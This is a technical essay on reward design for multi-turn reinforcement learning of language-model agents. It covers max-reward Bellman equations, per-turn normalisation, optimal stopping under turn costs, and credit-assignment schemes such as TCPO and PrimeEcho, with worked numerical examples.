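Many learning algorithms rely on the Bellman equation, which expresses the value of an action as its immediate reward plus the discounted value of what comes next. That makes sense for totals. Gottipati, Pathak and colleagues (2020), in *Maximum Reward Formulation in Reinforcement Learning*, wanted an agent to find one excellent drug molecule, not many fairly good ones, so they replaced the sum with a maximum:

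$$Q_{\max}(x,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\max\big(r(x,a),\ \gamma\, Q_{\max}(x',a')\big)\right].$$

Here $Q_{\max}(x,a)$ is meant to be the highest discounted reward the agent can expect after taking action $a$ in state $x$, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the possible next states and actions. The rewards in this equation are the scores themselves, not the gains.

The first test used a small grid of gold mines. The bottom row had the largest total, 27.5, but no mine there was worth more than 6. The top row totalled 26.8 and included a mine worth 9. In all ten runs, the ordinary algorithm learned to follow the bottom row, while the new one learned to follow the top row to the mine worth 9.

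The equation works when every action has a predictable result, as in the gold mines, but it can fail when chance is involved because the derivation moves an average inside the maximum. In the gambling problem, this means averaging the second step's possible outcomes and then comparing the average with the 6. The gamble averages 6, so the equation gives it a value of $\max(6, 6) = 6$. The safer option gets $\max(6, 8) = 8$ and wrongly ranks higher. Comparing each possible outcome with the 6 before averaging gives the gamble its correct value of 9.

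Veviurko and colleagues corrected the equation by adding the agent's record, $y$, to its inputs:

$$\hat q(x,a,y) = \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[\max\big(y',\ \hat q(x',a',y')\big)\right], \qquad y' = \frac{\max(r,\,y)}{\gamma}.$$

After each step, $y'$ carries forward the larger of the old record and the new reward. Dividing by $\gamma$ offsets the discount in front of the average, so the record doesn't lose value while the agent keeps searching. With no discounting, $y'$ is the running best. In the gambling problem, $y'$ is 6 after the first step, and the equation gives the correct values of 9 and 8.

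The researchers tested both equations in a maze where a random move sometimes replaced the agent's own. Agents using the corrected equation learned to reach the goal, while results with the older one were highly inconsistent. Agents using the corrected method also learned to push and slide a puck to a target with a simulated robot arm, which agents using the standard version of the same algorithm failed to learn. The standard version added up the scores from every step, so this result supports rewarding the best score over the sum of scores, but does not directly compare it with rewarding the sum of gains.

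When there is no discounting, Nägele and colleagues reach the same objective without a new equation. They add the record to the state, reward each gain over it and leave the learning algorithm unchanged. With discounting, the two approaches differ. Suppose an agent scores 0.40 and then 0.42, with a discount factor of 0.9. Veviurko and colleagues' return is the larger of 0.40 and $0.9 \times 0.42 = 0.378$, so the second attempt adds nothing. Nägele and colleagues' return is the sum of the discounted gains, $0.40 + 0.9 \times 0.02 = 0.418$, so the second attempt adds 0.018.

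### When training rescales each turn separately

All of this assumes that a gain of 0.01 counts one fortieth as much as a gain of 0.40. Some training methods for language models don't preserve that proportion. They rescale each turn's reward using only the rewards that other episodes earned on the same turn, subtracting that turn's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. *MTDrive* (2026), a method for training driving models, does this and applies the rescaled reward to the text the model wrote on that turn. *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration* (2026) describes a variant that adds up the rescaled rewards from the current turn onwards, then adds a separately rescaled reward for the outcome.

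In an example with four episodes of two turns each, every episode starts from a record of 0. Two episodes score 0.60 on the first turn and don't improve on the second. The other two each score 0.20 and then 0.21. The first-turn gains are 0.60 and 0.20, with a mean of 0.40 and a standard deviation of 0.20, so they normalise to +1 and −1. The second-turn gains are 0 and 0.01, with a mean of 0.005 and a standard deviation of 0.005, so they normalise to −1 and +1. After normalisation, the 0.01 improvement on the second turn exactly offsets the 0.40 deficit on the first.

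| How training treats the gains | Total for an episode ending at 0.60 | Total for an episode ending at 0.21 |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves them unchanged | 0.60 | 0.21 |
| Subtracts each turn's mean | 0.195 | −0.195 |
| Uses one mean and one standard deviation for all turns | 0.80 | −0.80 |
| Uses each turn's own mean and standard deviation | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, the sum no longer telescopes. If a turn's credit is the sum of its own rescaled gain and the later ones, every first attempt in this group gets a credit of zero. The difference between 0.60 and 0.20 would then have no effect on training, but training would strongly reinforce whatever produced the extra 0.01. Adding a rescaled reward for the final record would restore the preference for the better episodes, giving their first attempts a credit of +1 and those in the other episodes −1.

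The division causes the problem, as the second row of the table shows. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) makes the same distinction for methods that give each response a single reward. Subtracting the group's mean only scales the objective by a constant factor, which the learning rate can absorb, but dividing by the group's standard deviation changes the objective itself.

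Dividing every turn's reward by the same number is much safer. *SocialRL* (2026) pools the rewards from all turns and all episodes in a group, and proves that as the group grows, training moves in the direction of the original objective, with only the size of the step changed. The proof assumes that every episode has the same number of turns. If the lengths differ, subtracting the pooled mean on every turn also penalises longer episodes more.

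There is still a reason to treat turns separately. *A²TGPO* (2026), which trains agents that call tools such as search engines, argues that pooling distorts how good a turn looks, because what counts as a good result depends on when it happens. First attempts usually have the most room for improvement, so a later gain of 0.01 looks negligible next to a first gain of 0.60, even if the later gain took real skill. Rescaling by turn keeps a useful training signal in the later turns, but improvement is no longer measured in the same units throughout the episode.

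Rescaling by turn also compares attempts that started from different records. In the example, the second attempts that earned nothing had to beat 0.60, while those that earned 0.01 had to beat only 0.20. *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents* (2025) avoids this by sampling a group of alternatives from the same point in an episode, so they all start from the same record. But the number of samples grows exponentially with the number of turns, which makes the method impractical for long episodes.

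Liao and colleagues use a training signal that includes the gain over the running best. They rescale this signal by turn, then multiply it by a discount factor that shrinks with each turn. With a factor of 0.9, the second-turn credit of +1 in the example would fall to 0.9, still almost as large as the credit for the 0.60. Discounting after the rescaling depends only on when a gain arrives, so it can't restore the information about the gain's size that the division removed.

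## When does it pay the agent to try again, and when to stop?

An agent that can end the episode itself decides after every turn whether to submit its best version or try again. Economists study the same choice as search with recall, where "recall" means being able to go back to the best option found so far. A shopper comparing stores can do this, as can a worker collecting job offers or an agent that keeps its best program.

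### Free turns

If turns carry no penalty, an agent rewarded for the amount by which it beats its best result so far loses nothing when an attempt fails. Trying again is therefore better than stopping as long as there is any chance of improvement, and the best policy uses every available turn. Once improvement is impossible, stopping and continuing both earn zero.

Discounting doesn't change this. A later gain is worth less but still positive, and waiting for it doesn't reduce the gains the agent has already collected.

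### A cost for each turn

Now let each turn cost $c$, on the same scale as the score. If the record is $m$ and the next score is $X$, another turn is worth its cost when

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(0,\ X-m)] > c.$$

The left side is the expected gain over the best result so far. If each attempt is an independent draw from a distribution the agent knows, the best policy is to continue while the inequality holds and stop when it fails. Weitzman proved a more general result for options with different costs, delays and distributions in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (1979).

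The agent can decide whether to stop by looking only one turn ahead. The record never falls, so the expected gain from another attempt never rises. If the next turn isn't worth taking, no later turn will be either. An agent with two turns left should therefore stop at the same record as an agent with two hundred.

If every score between 0 and 1 is equally likely, the expected gain is

$$\int_m^1 (x-m)\,dx = \frac{(1-m)^2}{2}.$$

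The chance of beating the record is $1-m$, and the average margin when that happens is half of that, so the expected gain is $(1-m)^2/2$. Setting this equal to the cost $c$ gives a stopping point of $1-\sqrt{2c}$. *Applications. Markov Models*, a chapter on optimal stopping, derives the same result. With a cost of 0.02, the agent should stop once its record reaches 0.80. The expected gain is 0.08 at a record of 0.60, four times the cost, and 0.005 at a record of 0.90, a quarter of the cost.

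An agent that follows this rule takes five turns on average, because each attempt has a one-in-five chance of reaching 0.80. Its final record averages 0.90, and subtracting 0.10 for the turns leaves 0.80.

Adding rewards can change when the agent should stop. If the designer rewards both the final best score and each gain along the way, every improvement counts twice, but each turn still subtracts 0.02. The agent should then continue until its record reaches about 0.86. Without the penalty per turn, the same bonus would only rescale the objective, as shown earlier.

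### Choosing what to try next

An agent can often choose between a safe attempt and a risky one. Bayesian optimisation, a family of methods for finding good settings when each test is expensive, deals with this choice by predicting a range of scores for every untested candidate. According to *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization* (2018), the most common way to pick the next candidate is by its expected improvement, which is the expected gain over the best result so far. If the predicted score has a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the formula in *Practical Efficient Global Optimization is No-regret* (2026), turned round so that higher scores are better, is

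$$\text{EI} = (\mu-m)\,\Phi(z) + \sigma\,\phi(z), \qquad z = \frac{\mu-m}{\sigma}.$$

Here $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$, and $\phi(z)$ is the height of the normal curve at $z$.

Suppose the record is 0.70. A small tweak has a predicted score of 0.71 with a standard deviation of 0.01, and a complete rewrite has a predicted score of 0.65 with a standard deviation of 0.12. The expected improvement over the record is about 0.011 for the tweak and 0.027 for the rewrite. If each turn subtracts 0.02 from the reward, only the rewrite is worth trying, even though its predicted score is below the record.

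Weitzman gives a similar example of a company that has two possible research projects and would end up using only one. The first saves 100 or 55 with equal probability. The second saves 240 with probability 0.2 and nothing otherwise. The first project has the higher average saving, costs less and finishes sooner, but the best plan starts with the second. If that project fails, the company can still try the first.

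Xie, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-aware Stopping for Bayesian Optimization*, use the same comparison, ending the search when no remaining candidate has an expected improvement greater than its cost. They prove that, on average, this does no worse than stopping after the first test, counting both the quality of the result and the cost of finding it. The guarantee is modest, but they say no earlier stopping rule for Bayesian optimisation had one of this kind.

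The rule requires a common unit for scores and costs. In one of their examples, a user who would spend 1,000 seconds of computing to gain 0.01 in accuracy is valuing each second at 0.00001 of accuracy. The designer of a reward similarly has to decide how much gain in score a turn is worth.

### Discounting the final result

Instead of charging for turns, a designer can pay the best score when the agent stops and multiply it by 0.95 for every turn taken. The agent compares its record, $m$, with 0.95 times the record it expects after one more attempt. For uniform scores, the two are equal when

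$$m = 0.95\left(m + \frac{(1-m)^2}{2}\right),$$

which gives a stopping point of about 0.72.

This discount gives the agent a reason to stop because waiting shrinks its whole reward, including the part it has already secured. Discounting each gain separately gives it no such reason, since it has already collected the earlier gains. In Weitzman's model, the searcher likewise receives no reward until the search ends, and Weitzman warns that his rule can fail if the searcher collects some of the reward earlier.

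Waiting one turn reduces the agent's reward by 5 percent of its record. That is 0.036 at a record of 0.72, 0.01 at 0.20 and nothing at 0. An agent that has never produced a working program therefore has no reason to give up, even on an impossible task. A fixed penalty of 0.02 per turn would give it one. If a correct program is worth 1 and anything else is worth 0, another turn is then worth taking only while the chance of success is above 2 percent.

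### Stopping after several failures

A simpler rule is to stop after $k$ turns in a row without progress. Xie and colleagues say such rules are common but can end a search too early or too late.

Both mistakes appear in the uniform example. Suppose $k$ is 3 and the agent has just reached a record of 0.60. The next three attempts all fail with probability $0.6^3$, or about 22 percent. If they do, the rule stops the agent when it should continue, because the failures haven't changed the record or the distribution of scores, and the expected gain is still 0.08. If the record is 0.90, the agent should stop at once, but the rule makes it take at least three more turns. Those turns cost 0.06 in total, and none of them has an expected gain above 0.005.

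The table compares three rules when scores are uniform and each turn carries a penalty of 0.02. With this penalty, the best fixed number of turns is six and the best value of $k$ is three.

| Rule | Average number of turns | Average final record | Final record minus turn costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at a record of 0.80 | 5 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Always take six turns | 6 | 0.86 | 0.74 |
| Stop after three turns in a row without progress | 6.25 | 0.85 | 0.73 |

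In this example, counting failures does slightly worse than ignoring the scores. Weitzman notes that when the draws are independent and the searcher knows their distributions, the best result so far contains all the useful information from past results.

### When a failure is informative

An agent working on a real program doesn't know how much faster the program could be, so each failure is evidence that little improvement is left. Rothschild (1974), in *Searching for the Lowest Price When the Distribution of Prices Is Unknown*, studied shoppers who similarly don't know what prices are available. Shoppers who keep seeing high prices become discouraged and will generally accept prices they would have refused earlier. Rothschild shows that each shopper will visit only a limited number of stores.

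Suppose an agent has a record of 0.60, and each turn deducts 0.02 from its reward. The agent thinks there is an even chance that no improvement is possible. If improvement is possible, its scores are uniform between 0 and 1, and an attempt is worth 0.10 on average, with 0.08 for the immediate gain and 0.02 for the chance to continue from a better record. The agent has to multiply this 0.10 by the probability that improvement is possible, which falls with every failure.

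| Failures so far | Probability that improvement is possible | Expected value of another attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.050 |
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.038 |
| 2 | 0.26 | 0.026 |
| 3 | 0.18 | 0.018 |

With these numbers, the agent should stop after three failures, as under the simple rule. But with a record of 0.20, it should stop after two, because failing to beat such a low record is stronger evidence that something is blocking progress.

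Stopping points can still work when the searcher learns as it goes, as Adam (1999) showed in *Learning While Searching for the Best Alternative* for a large class of learning rules. Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi (2025), in *Optimal Stopping vs Best-Of-N for Inference Time Optimization*, apply the idea to language models that write several answers to one prompt. Their program estimates the distribution of high scores from the answers so far, calculates a deliberately optimistic stopping point, and stops when the best answer reaches it. In tests with four language models and 200 prompts, it matched the quality achieved by generating a fixed number of answers, but generated 15 to 35 percent fewer. It saved the most when the quality target was strict.

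Counting failures can also work well in practice. Xie and colleagues compared rules for when to stop searching for a better image-recognition network, using three sets of images. On two of the three, stopping after five tests without progress balanced quality and cost better than the rule they proposed. However, they didn't let any rule stop the search during an initial period (20 tests in the main experiments), which protected the five-test rule from early unlucky streaks.

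Failures also matter when each attempt builds on the last one. *Applications. Markov Models* includes a problem in which every step raises or lowers the current score by one point with equal probability, and the searcher's reward is the highest score reached minus a penalty for each step. The best rule is to stop once the current score has fallen far enough below the record, which is four or five points when the penalty is a tenth of a point. An agent that always edits its latest version is in a similar position, but one that can go back to its best version doesn't need to stop because of a bad edit.

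### Turn costs in training

*Progress-SQL* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained a language model to turn questions into database queries in up to four turns. After each wrong query, the model received hints based on a comparison with the correct one. The episode ended at the first correct query, and the reward for it started at 2 and halved with each turn.

When the researchers trained the model without the halving, it took more turns and relied more on the hints. With a single turn and no hints, it answered 47.5 percent of questions correctly on BIRD, a standard set of database questions. The model trained with the halving got 64.3 percent right, and the original model got 52.3 percent.

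Free turns may not be the only reason for the drop. The reward also included a bonus for improvement between the first query and the last, with a penalty of 0.25 if there was none. Without the halving, a correct first query earned 1.75 from these two parts of the reward, while a correct second query earned 2 plus the improvement, so the model earned more by succeeding late.

Researchers disagree about whether to penalize extra turns. *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-Turn LLM Reasoning* (2025) describes a reward that shrinks with each turn before the correct answer, and a penalty for repeating answers. *Learning from Failures in Multi-Attempt Reinforcement Learning* (2025) doesn't penalize extra attempts, so that the model can explore in the early ones. Leaving out the penalty makes sense if the user cares only about the final answer and the episode ends at the first success, but it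 doesn't teach the model when a task isn't worth pursuing.

Even with a penalty for each turn, the agent needs some idea of its chances to decide whether to try again. In *Calibrate-Then-Act*, Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026) gave a small language model 100 problems in which one of three boxes held a prize. The model could check boxes before choosing one, but each check shrank the prize. It followed the best policy in 94 percent of the problems when the prompt gave the probability for each box, compared with 23 percent without them. The model couldn't work out the best policy without the probabilities, so the result mainly shows that it could do the reasoning when given them. In a separate file-reading task, a model trained on a discounted reward without such estimates always ran a test first, however much testing reduced the reward.

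### What the reward has to contain

Iterating until no progress is left is the best policy only if the reward rises with the record and each extra turn carries a penalty. Rewarding each gain, or rewarding the best score at the end, can make the reward rise with the record. The penalty can be a fixed deduction per turn or a discount on the final result, though the discount has no effect when the record is 0.

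The penalty for each turn also has to be small enough. Suppose the score is the fraction of ten tests that a program passes, so the smallest gain is 0.10. If the agent has at least a 5 percent chance of passing another test whenever progress is possible, each turn it takes then has an expected gain of at least 0.005. With any positive penalty below 0.005, an agent that can tell whether progress is possible does best to continue while it is and stop when it isn't. An agent that can't tell will sometimes stop too early or continue too long.

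When scores can improve by arbitrarily small amounts, no positive penalty per turn has this effect. In the uniform example, cutting the penalty from 0.02 to 0.0002 raises the stopping point from 0.80 to 0.98, but also the average number of turns from 5 to 50. The agent stops once the improvement it can expect from another turn is smaller than the penalty, so the designer controls the stopping point by setting the penalty.

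Finally, training has to let the agent stop. If every episode runs for the full number of turns, as in Liao and colleagues' training, a fixed penalty per turn lowers every episode's reward by the same amount and cancels out of GRPO's advantages.

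## How are turns and whole episodes scored for language-model agents?

Researchers who train language models over several turns seldom reward only the gain over the best result so far. That reward gives an agent nothing for leaving a correct answer alone or for a failed attempt that makes the next one work. Some designs address this by calculating a credit for each turn, and others by using a different number to score the whole episode.

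### The terms in TCPO

Liao and colleagues published the most detailed per-turn design, TCPO, in August 2026. It takes the scores an evaluator has already given and turns them into a separate credit for every turn. Three of its terms compare the new score with the running best:

$$c_t = \alpha_+\max(0,\ s_t - m_{t-1}) + \alpha_0 K_t - \alpha_- D_t\max(0,\ m_{t-1} - s_t).$$

The designer sets the three weights, $\alpha_+$, $\alpha_0$ and $\alpha_-$. $D_t$ is 1 if the agent succeeded before this turn and 0 otherwise. Success means answering correctly in math and passing every test in programming. $K_t$ is 1 if the agent had already succeeded and the new score equals the record.

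The first term of the score is the gain over the best result so far. The second is a fixed reward for keeping a solved task solved, and the third is a penalty for breaking a solved task. This penalty doesn't apply before the first success, so until then an agent can try a different approach and do worse for a while without lowering its score.

These three terms give no credit to a turn that comes before success and doesn't raise the record. Some of these turns are wasted, but others help the agent succeed later. TCPO tries to tell them apart with delayed credit, which is the best score the agent reached later in the episode minus the average of that score across other episodes on the same task that also didn't raise their record at that turn. The turn gets positive credit if its episode later beat that average.

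Suppose an agent submits five versions of a program, which pass 40, 20, 100, 100 and 80 percent of the tests. In this example, gains, losses and delayed credit each have a weight of 1, and keeping a task solved earns 0.10. Suppose also that the comparable episodes reached 0.70 on average after an unproductive second turn.

| Turn | Score | Running best before the turn | Adjacent difference | TCPO credit | Reason for the credit |
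|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | New record |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.40 | −0.20 | 0.30 | Later success |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.60 | New record |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.10 | Solution kept |
| 5 | 0.80 | 1.00 | −0.20 | −0.20 | Solution broken |

The adjacent difference penalizes turn 2, but TCPO rewards it because the agent went on to reach 1.00 where similar episodes reached 0.70.

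That reward could be a mistake, because turn 3 might have fixed the program whatever the agent did on turn 2. TCPO therefore checks some of these turns, choosing ones where the model wrote text to which it had assigned a low probability, up to 5 for each math problem and 10 for each programming problem. For each chosen turn, it returns to the same point in the episode, samples eight alternative attempts and scores them. The new credit is the original attempt's score minus the average score of the alternatives, and it replaces the delayed credit unless all the scores are the same.

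When an evaluator only marks answers right or wrong, this check can never give a failed attempt positive credit, because the attempt scored 0 and the alternatives can't average less than that. Liao and colleagues acknowledge this and rely on delayed credit to reward useful failures in such tasks.

One weakness of TCPO is that a turn that raises the record gets no delayed credit or any other share of later gains. Two first versions that each pass 40 percent of the tests therefore get the same reward for that turn, even if one needs only a small repair to work and the other is a dead end.

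### Does the running best make the difference?

To compare six ways of assigning credit, Liao and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model, with each one. They tested the trained models on MATH-500, a set of 500 math problems, and LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. A problem counted as solved if any of eight episodes contained a correct answer on any turn. Before this training, the model solved 29.8 percent of MATH-500 and 12.6 percent of LiveCodeBench.

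| Credit for each turn | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| One reward for the whole episode | 56.6% | 27.9% |
| Raw score of the turn | 59.0% | 30.3% |
| Adjacent difference | 59.8% | 30.4% |
| Gain over the running best, plus terms for keeping and breaking a solution | 62.2% | 31.5% |
| The same, plus delayed credit | 63.4% | 31.7% |
| Full TCPO, with the check on alternatives | 65.2% | 32.2% |

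Liao and colleagues take the rise from 59.8 to 62.2 percent as evidence that the best score so far is a better reference than the previous score. But the new rule also added a reward for keeping a solution and a separately weighted penalty for breaking one. No run rewarded only the gain over the best score so far, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the rise came from changing the reference.

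In math, the choice between comparing a turn with the running best and comparing it with the previous turn probably matters very little. The agents had three turns in training, so if each answer is simply right or wrong, an episode can follow only eight patterns, and the choice affects the scores in two of them. If the answers are right, wrong, right, the adjacent difference rewards the agent twice for the same answer, while the gain over the running best rewards it once. If they are right, wrong, wrong, TCPO penalizes the third answer for still being below the running best, while the adjacent difference does not.

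The reward for keeping a solution affects many more episodes, partly because these rules rescale credit separately for each turn. Suppose that on the second turn of eight episodes, four agents keep an answer that was already right, two repair a wrong answer and two stay wrong. The table shows the credit before and after rescaling, excluding delayed credit.

| Second turn | Episodes | Adjacent difference | Rescaled | With 0.5 for keeping a right answer | Rescaled |
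|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays right | 4 | 0 | −0.58 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Wrong, then right | 2 | 1 | 1.73 | 1 | 1.41 |
| Stays wrong | 2 | 0 | −0.58 | 0 | −1.41 |

With the adjacent difference, training discourages a right answer on the second turn exactly as much as a wrong one, because other agents had wrong answers to fix. A reward for keeping a right answer removes this effect. This reward is a likelier explanation for most of the improvement in math than the change of reference, but confirming that would take another training run.

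The test counts a problem as solved at the first right answer, so it can't show whether the trained models keep their correct answers. The reward terms for keeping and breaking a solution can therefore improve test results only indirectly, by making right answers more common.

The step is also small. The 2.4-point difference on MATH-500 is 12 problems, and each percentage has a sampling error of about 2 points. The overall trend is more convincing because every added term raised the score on both benchmarks. The full method scored 8.6 points higher than the single episode reward on MATH-500 and 4.3 points higher on LiveCodeBench.

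The check on alternatives worked only when it was aimed at the improbable turns. Checking the same number of turns at random left the MATH-500 result at 63.4 percent. Checking every eligible turn raised it to 66.8 percent but lengthened training by 11 percent, compared with 3 percent for standard TCPO. When the researchers also trained the model on the alternative attempts, the result rose to 69.2 percent and training took 25 percent longer. Part of that 4-point gain over standard TCPO came from the additional training data rather than from better credit assignment.

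Successful episodes on MATH-500 also needed fewer turns with TCPO (1.59) than with a single episode reward (1.84). This may be mostly because TCPO gives extra weight to early turns, rather than because of the running best.

TCPO also worked on longer tasks. In AppWorld, a simulated set of apps that an agent operates for a user, a larger model trained with TCPO completed 74.4 percent of the tasks in one test set and 49.9 percent in another. The same model trained with GVPO, another method that assigns credit in detail, completed 72.6 and 49.4 percent. The useful number of training turns varied widely. Results levelled off at about three turns on MATH-500 and five on LiveCodeBench, but in AppWorld a model trained with one turn reached only 84 percent of the performance of one trained with twenty.

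### Mixing improvement with the score itself

The reward in *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, which averages the improvement with the new score, trains a small statistical rule and not the language models themselves. In each round, the rule chooses which other model's answer a language model reads before revising its own. In symbols, the reward is

$$r_t = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(s_t - s_{t-1}) + s_t\big] = s_t - \tfrac{1}{2}s_{t-1}.$$

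For right-or-wrong answers, correcting a wrong answer earns 1, keeping a right answer earns 0.5, staying wrong earns 0, and changing a right answer to a wrong one loses 0.5. TCPO's first three terms would give the same amounts from one turn to the next if the term for gains had a weight of 1 and the other two had weights of 0.5.

A rule for choosing partners needs a reward that includes the new score as well as the improvement, because the rule's inputs don't include whether the current answer is right. They include only how much the answers differ from one another, how well each partner has done before and which round it is. If improvement were the only reward, a partner consulted mostly by models that were already right would look useless. Including the new score gives that partner some credit. If the old score were also an input, subtracting all, half or none of it should leave the same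 partner looking best, since that score is fixed before the choice is made.

The two designs differ when scores can be partial. For questions with written answers, the paper's score measures how many words an answer shares with the correct one. A model whose score stays at 0.40 earns a reward of 0.20 in every round, although it could still improve. TCPO rewards an unchanged score only after the agent has succeeded.

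### Credit for what comes later

Baronio and colleagues faced a different problem with Kevin, their kernel-writing model, because a correct kernel can always become faster. They first considered rewarding the whole episode for its last kernel, as the earlier method RLEF does. In one of their examples, the model writes a correct and fast kernel on the third turn, then tries a more aggressive optimisation on the fourth and fails. Under that scheme, all four turns would receive a reward of 0.

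Rewarding every turn for the best kernel avoids this but doesn't solve the problem of credit assignment. Baronio and colleagues say they would also have to discard every turn after the best one, wasting the computing time those turns used. If each turn earns only the score of its own kernel, a turn that produces a failed kernel earns nothing, even if it leads to a fast one.

They settled on crediting each turn with its own score and the scores that follow, discounted by how far away they are. They tried both a sum and a maximum:

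$$R_t^{\text{sum}} = \sum_{i=t}^{T}\gamma^{\,i-t}s_i, \qquad R_t^{\text{max}} = \max_{i\ge t}\ \gamma^{\,i-t}s_i.$$

The sum favours producing many good kernels, while the maximum favours producing one excellent kernel.

The table shows how differently these rules assign credit in a seven-turn episode from Baronio and colleagues' tests. It uses Kevin's score for a correct kernel, which is 0.3 plus the speedup, and assumes that the speedup stayed at 1.19 on turns 5 and 6, where minor changes had no measurable effect.

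| Turn | What the model did | Speedup | Score | Sum, discount factor 0.4 | Maximum, discount factor 0.8 | Gain over the running best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wrote a correct kernel | 1.06 | 1.36 | 1.66 | 1.36 | 1.36 |
| 2 | Wrote code that didn't compile | – | 0 | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0 |
| 3 | Reordered the loops, badly | 0.61 | 0.91 | 1.90 | 1.19 | 0 |
| 4 | Reordered them again | 1.19 | 1.49 | 2.47 | 1.49 | 0.13 |
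| 5 | Made minor changes | 1.19 | 1.49 | 2.44 | 1.49 | 0 |
| 6 | Made minor changes | 1.19 | 1.49 | 2.38 | 1.78 | 0 |
| 7 | Unrolled the loops | 1.93 | 2.23 | 2.23 | 2.23 | 0.74 |

The sum gives the breakthrough on turn 7 less credit than each of the three turns before it, two of which achieved nothing measurable, because the last turn has no later scores to add. With a discount factor of 0.4, the last turn earns more than the one before it only if its score is at least 1.67 times as high. The maximum gives the breakthrough the most credit, but it also gives turn 6 extra credit just for coming right before it. The gain over the running best picks out the two real advances after turn 1, but on its own it gives nothing to turn 3, where the model first tried the idea that worked on turn 4.

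Kevin's training compares all the turns from all the episodes on a task, so the last turn tends to look worse than it is. If every kernel in a four-turn episode scores 1.30, the credits from first turn to last are 2.11, 2.03, 1.82 and 1.30. When training ran for too long, Kevin began to write nonsense, first on the final turn and then on earlier ones. The low credit for final turns may have contributed, but Baronio and colleagues treat the nonsense as a general problem of unstable training and didn't test whether the low credit played a part.

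The paper compares the sum and the maximum, each with discount factors of 0.4 and 0.8, in tests with up to eight turns. The sum with a factor of 0.4 started behind but improved the most over eight turns. The maximum with a factor of 0.8 did better when the model had fewer turns. The paper plots these results as curves without giving the numbers.

For the final version of Kevin, the researchers chose the sum with a factor of 0.4 and trained with four turns. The next table shows its results with a fixed total of 128 kernels per task, divided into episodes of different lengths. Each figure is the speedup of the fastest correct kernel, averaged over 100 new tasks, with unsolved tasks counted as 0.

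| Model | 128 episodes of 1 turn | 32 episodes of 4 turns | 16 episodes of 8 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kevin, trained over several turns | 0.65 | 1.02 | 1.10 |
| Same starting model, trained on single turns | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| Starting model | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.53 |

Kevin was slightly worse than the single-turn model when neither could revise its work, and much better when both could. With eight turns, both solved 82 percent of the tasks, so Kevin's advantage was in making kernels faster, not in getting more of them to work. This is good evidence for training over several turns, but little evidence about rewarding the running best, which Baronio and colleagues didn't test.

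### Putting the first attempt first

Cheng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *MusaCoder*, also trained models to write kernels, but they cared most about the first attempt, because users and benchmarks mainly judge a model on its first answer and every extra turn takes time to compile, run and check. They also argue that rewarding only the last or best attempt would encourage a model to start with weaker kernels and rely on feedback to fix them.

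Their reward, called PrimeEcho, mixes the first score with the best one and adds a bonus for early success, $b$:

$$R = 0.75\,s_1 + 0.25\,m_T + b = s_1 + 0.25\,(m_T - s_1) + b.$$

The first score counts in full, but any later rise in the best score so far counts for only a quarter. The bonus is $\beta_1$ for success on the first turn, a smaller $\beta_2$ for success on the second, and zero after that.

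MusaCoder scores a kernel −1 if it doesn't compile or gives only wrong results, and 1 plus a bonus for speed if it's correct. The table compares PrimeEcho with a reward equal to the best score, for kernels that either fail completely or are correct but no faster than the reference program.

| First correct kernel | Best score as the reward | PrimeEcho |
|---|---|---|
| Turn 1 | 1 | $1 + \beta_1$ |
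| Turn 2 | 1 | $-0.5 + \beta_2$ |
| Turn 3 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Never | −1 | −1 |

The later turns help to calculate this reward, but training applies it only to the text of the first turn. Including later turns in the reward solves a problem with hard tasks. If eight first attempts all fail completely, they get the same score, and a model trained on single turns learns nothing from them. With PrimeEcho, attempts that the model later repaired earn more than the rest, so training favours first attempts that are at least close to working.

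A drawback of PrimeEcho is that it doesn't directly train the model to make repairs. It also doesn't train the model to speed up a working kernel over several turns. The episode ends as soon as a kernel passes, or after three turns, so speed counts only in the first version that works.

During training, the average number of turns fell steadily while the reward rose. The formula should produce this pattern, since it gives the highest reward for immediate success and training acts only on first attempts. The decline therefore isn't evidence that the model learned to recognize when further work would be pointless.

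Cheng and colleagues tested their larger model with eight separate attempts at each task, without feedback. With PrimeEcho in training, 88.6 percent of the attempts were correct, compared with 83.5 percent without it. With PrimeEcho, 15.0 percent of kernels were both correct and more than 10 percent faster than PyTorch, the standard software they were meant to replace, compared with 13.9 percent without it. These results support the design for its stated purpose, but they don't separate the effect of the first-score weight from that of the bonus.

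### A bonus for beating the first attempt

*MM-ReCoder* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to look at a picture of a chart and write a program that redraws it. The model then sees the chart its program drew, or the error message if the program crashed, and writes a second version.

Getting models to improve a chart that already works was hard. When Qwen3-VL-8B, an existing model, revised its programs, its average score rose by 1.5 points out of 100 because fewer programs crashed. Among the charts it drew successfully both times, the average score fell by about 1 point.

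Tang and colleagues therefore tested a reward with an explicit bonus for improvement:

$$R = s_2 + w\,s_1 + \eta\,\mathbf{1}[s_2 > s_1].$$

The weight $w$ sets how much the first score counts. The last term adds a fixed bonus, $\eta$, whenever the second score is higher, however small the difference. Scores run from 0 to 1 in the formula, but the table gives average scores out of 100. It also gives the share of charts that improved, among those drawn both times, and how often the model repeated its first program.

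| Training | First score | Second score | Charts improved | Program repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second score only | 81.8 | 83.9 | 3.4% | 46.9% |
| Second score and a bonus of 0.1 | 66.7 | 84.3 | 87.5% | 0.3% |
| Second score, half the first score and a bonus of 0.1 | 85.0 | 85.5 | 2.2% | 55.6% |
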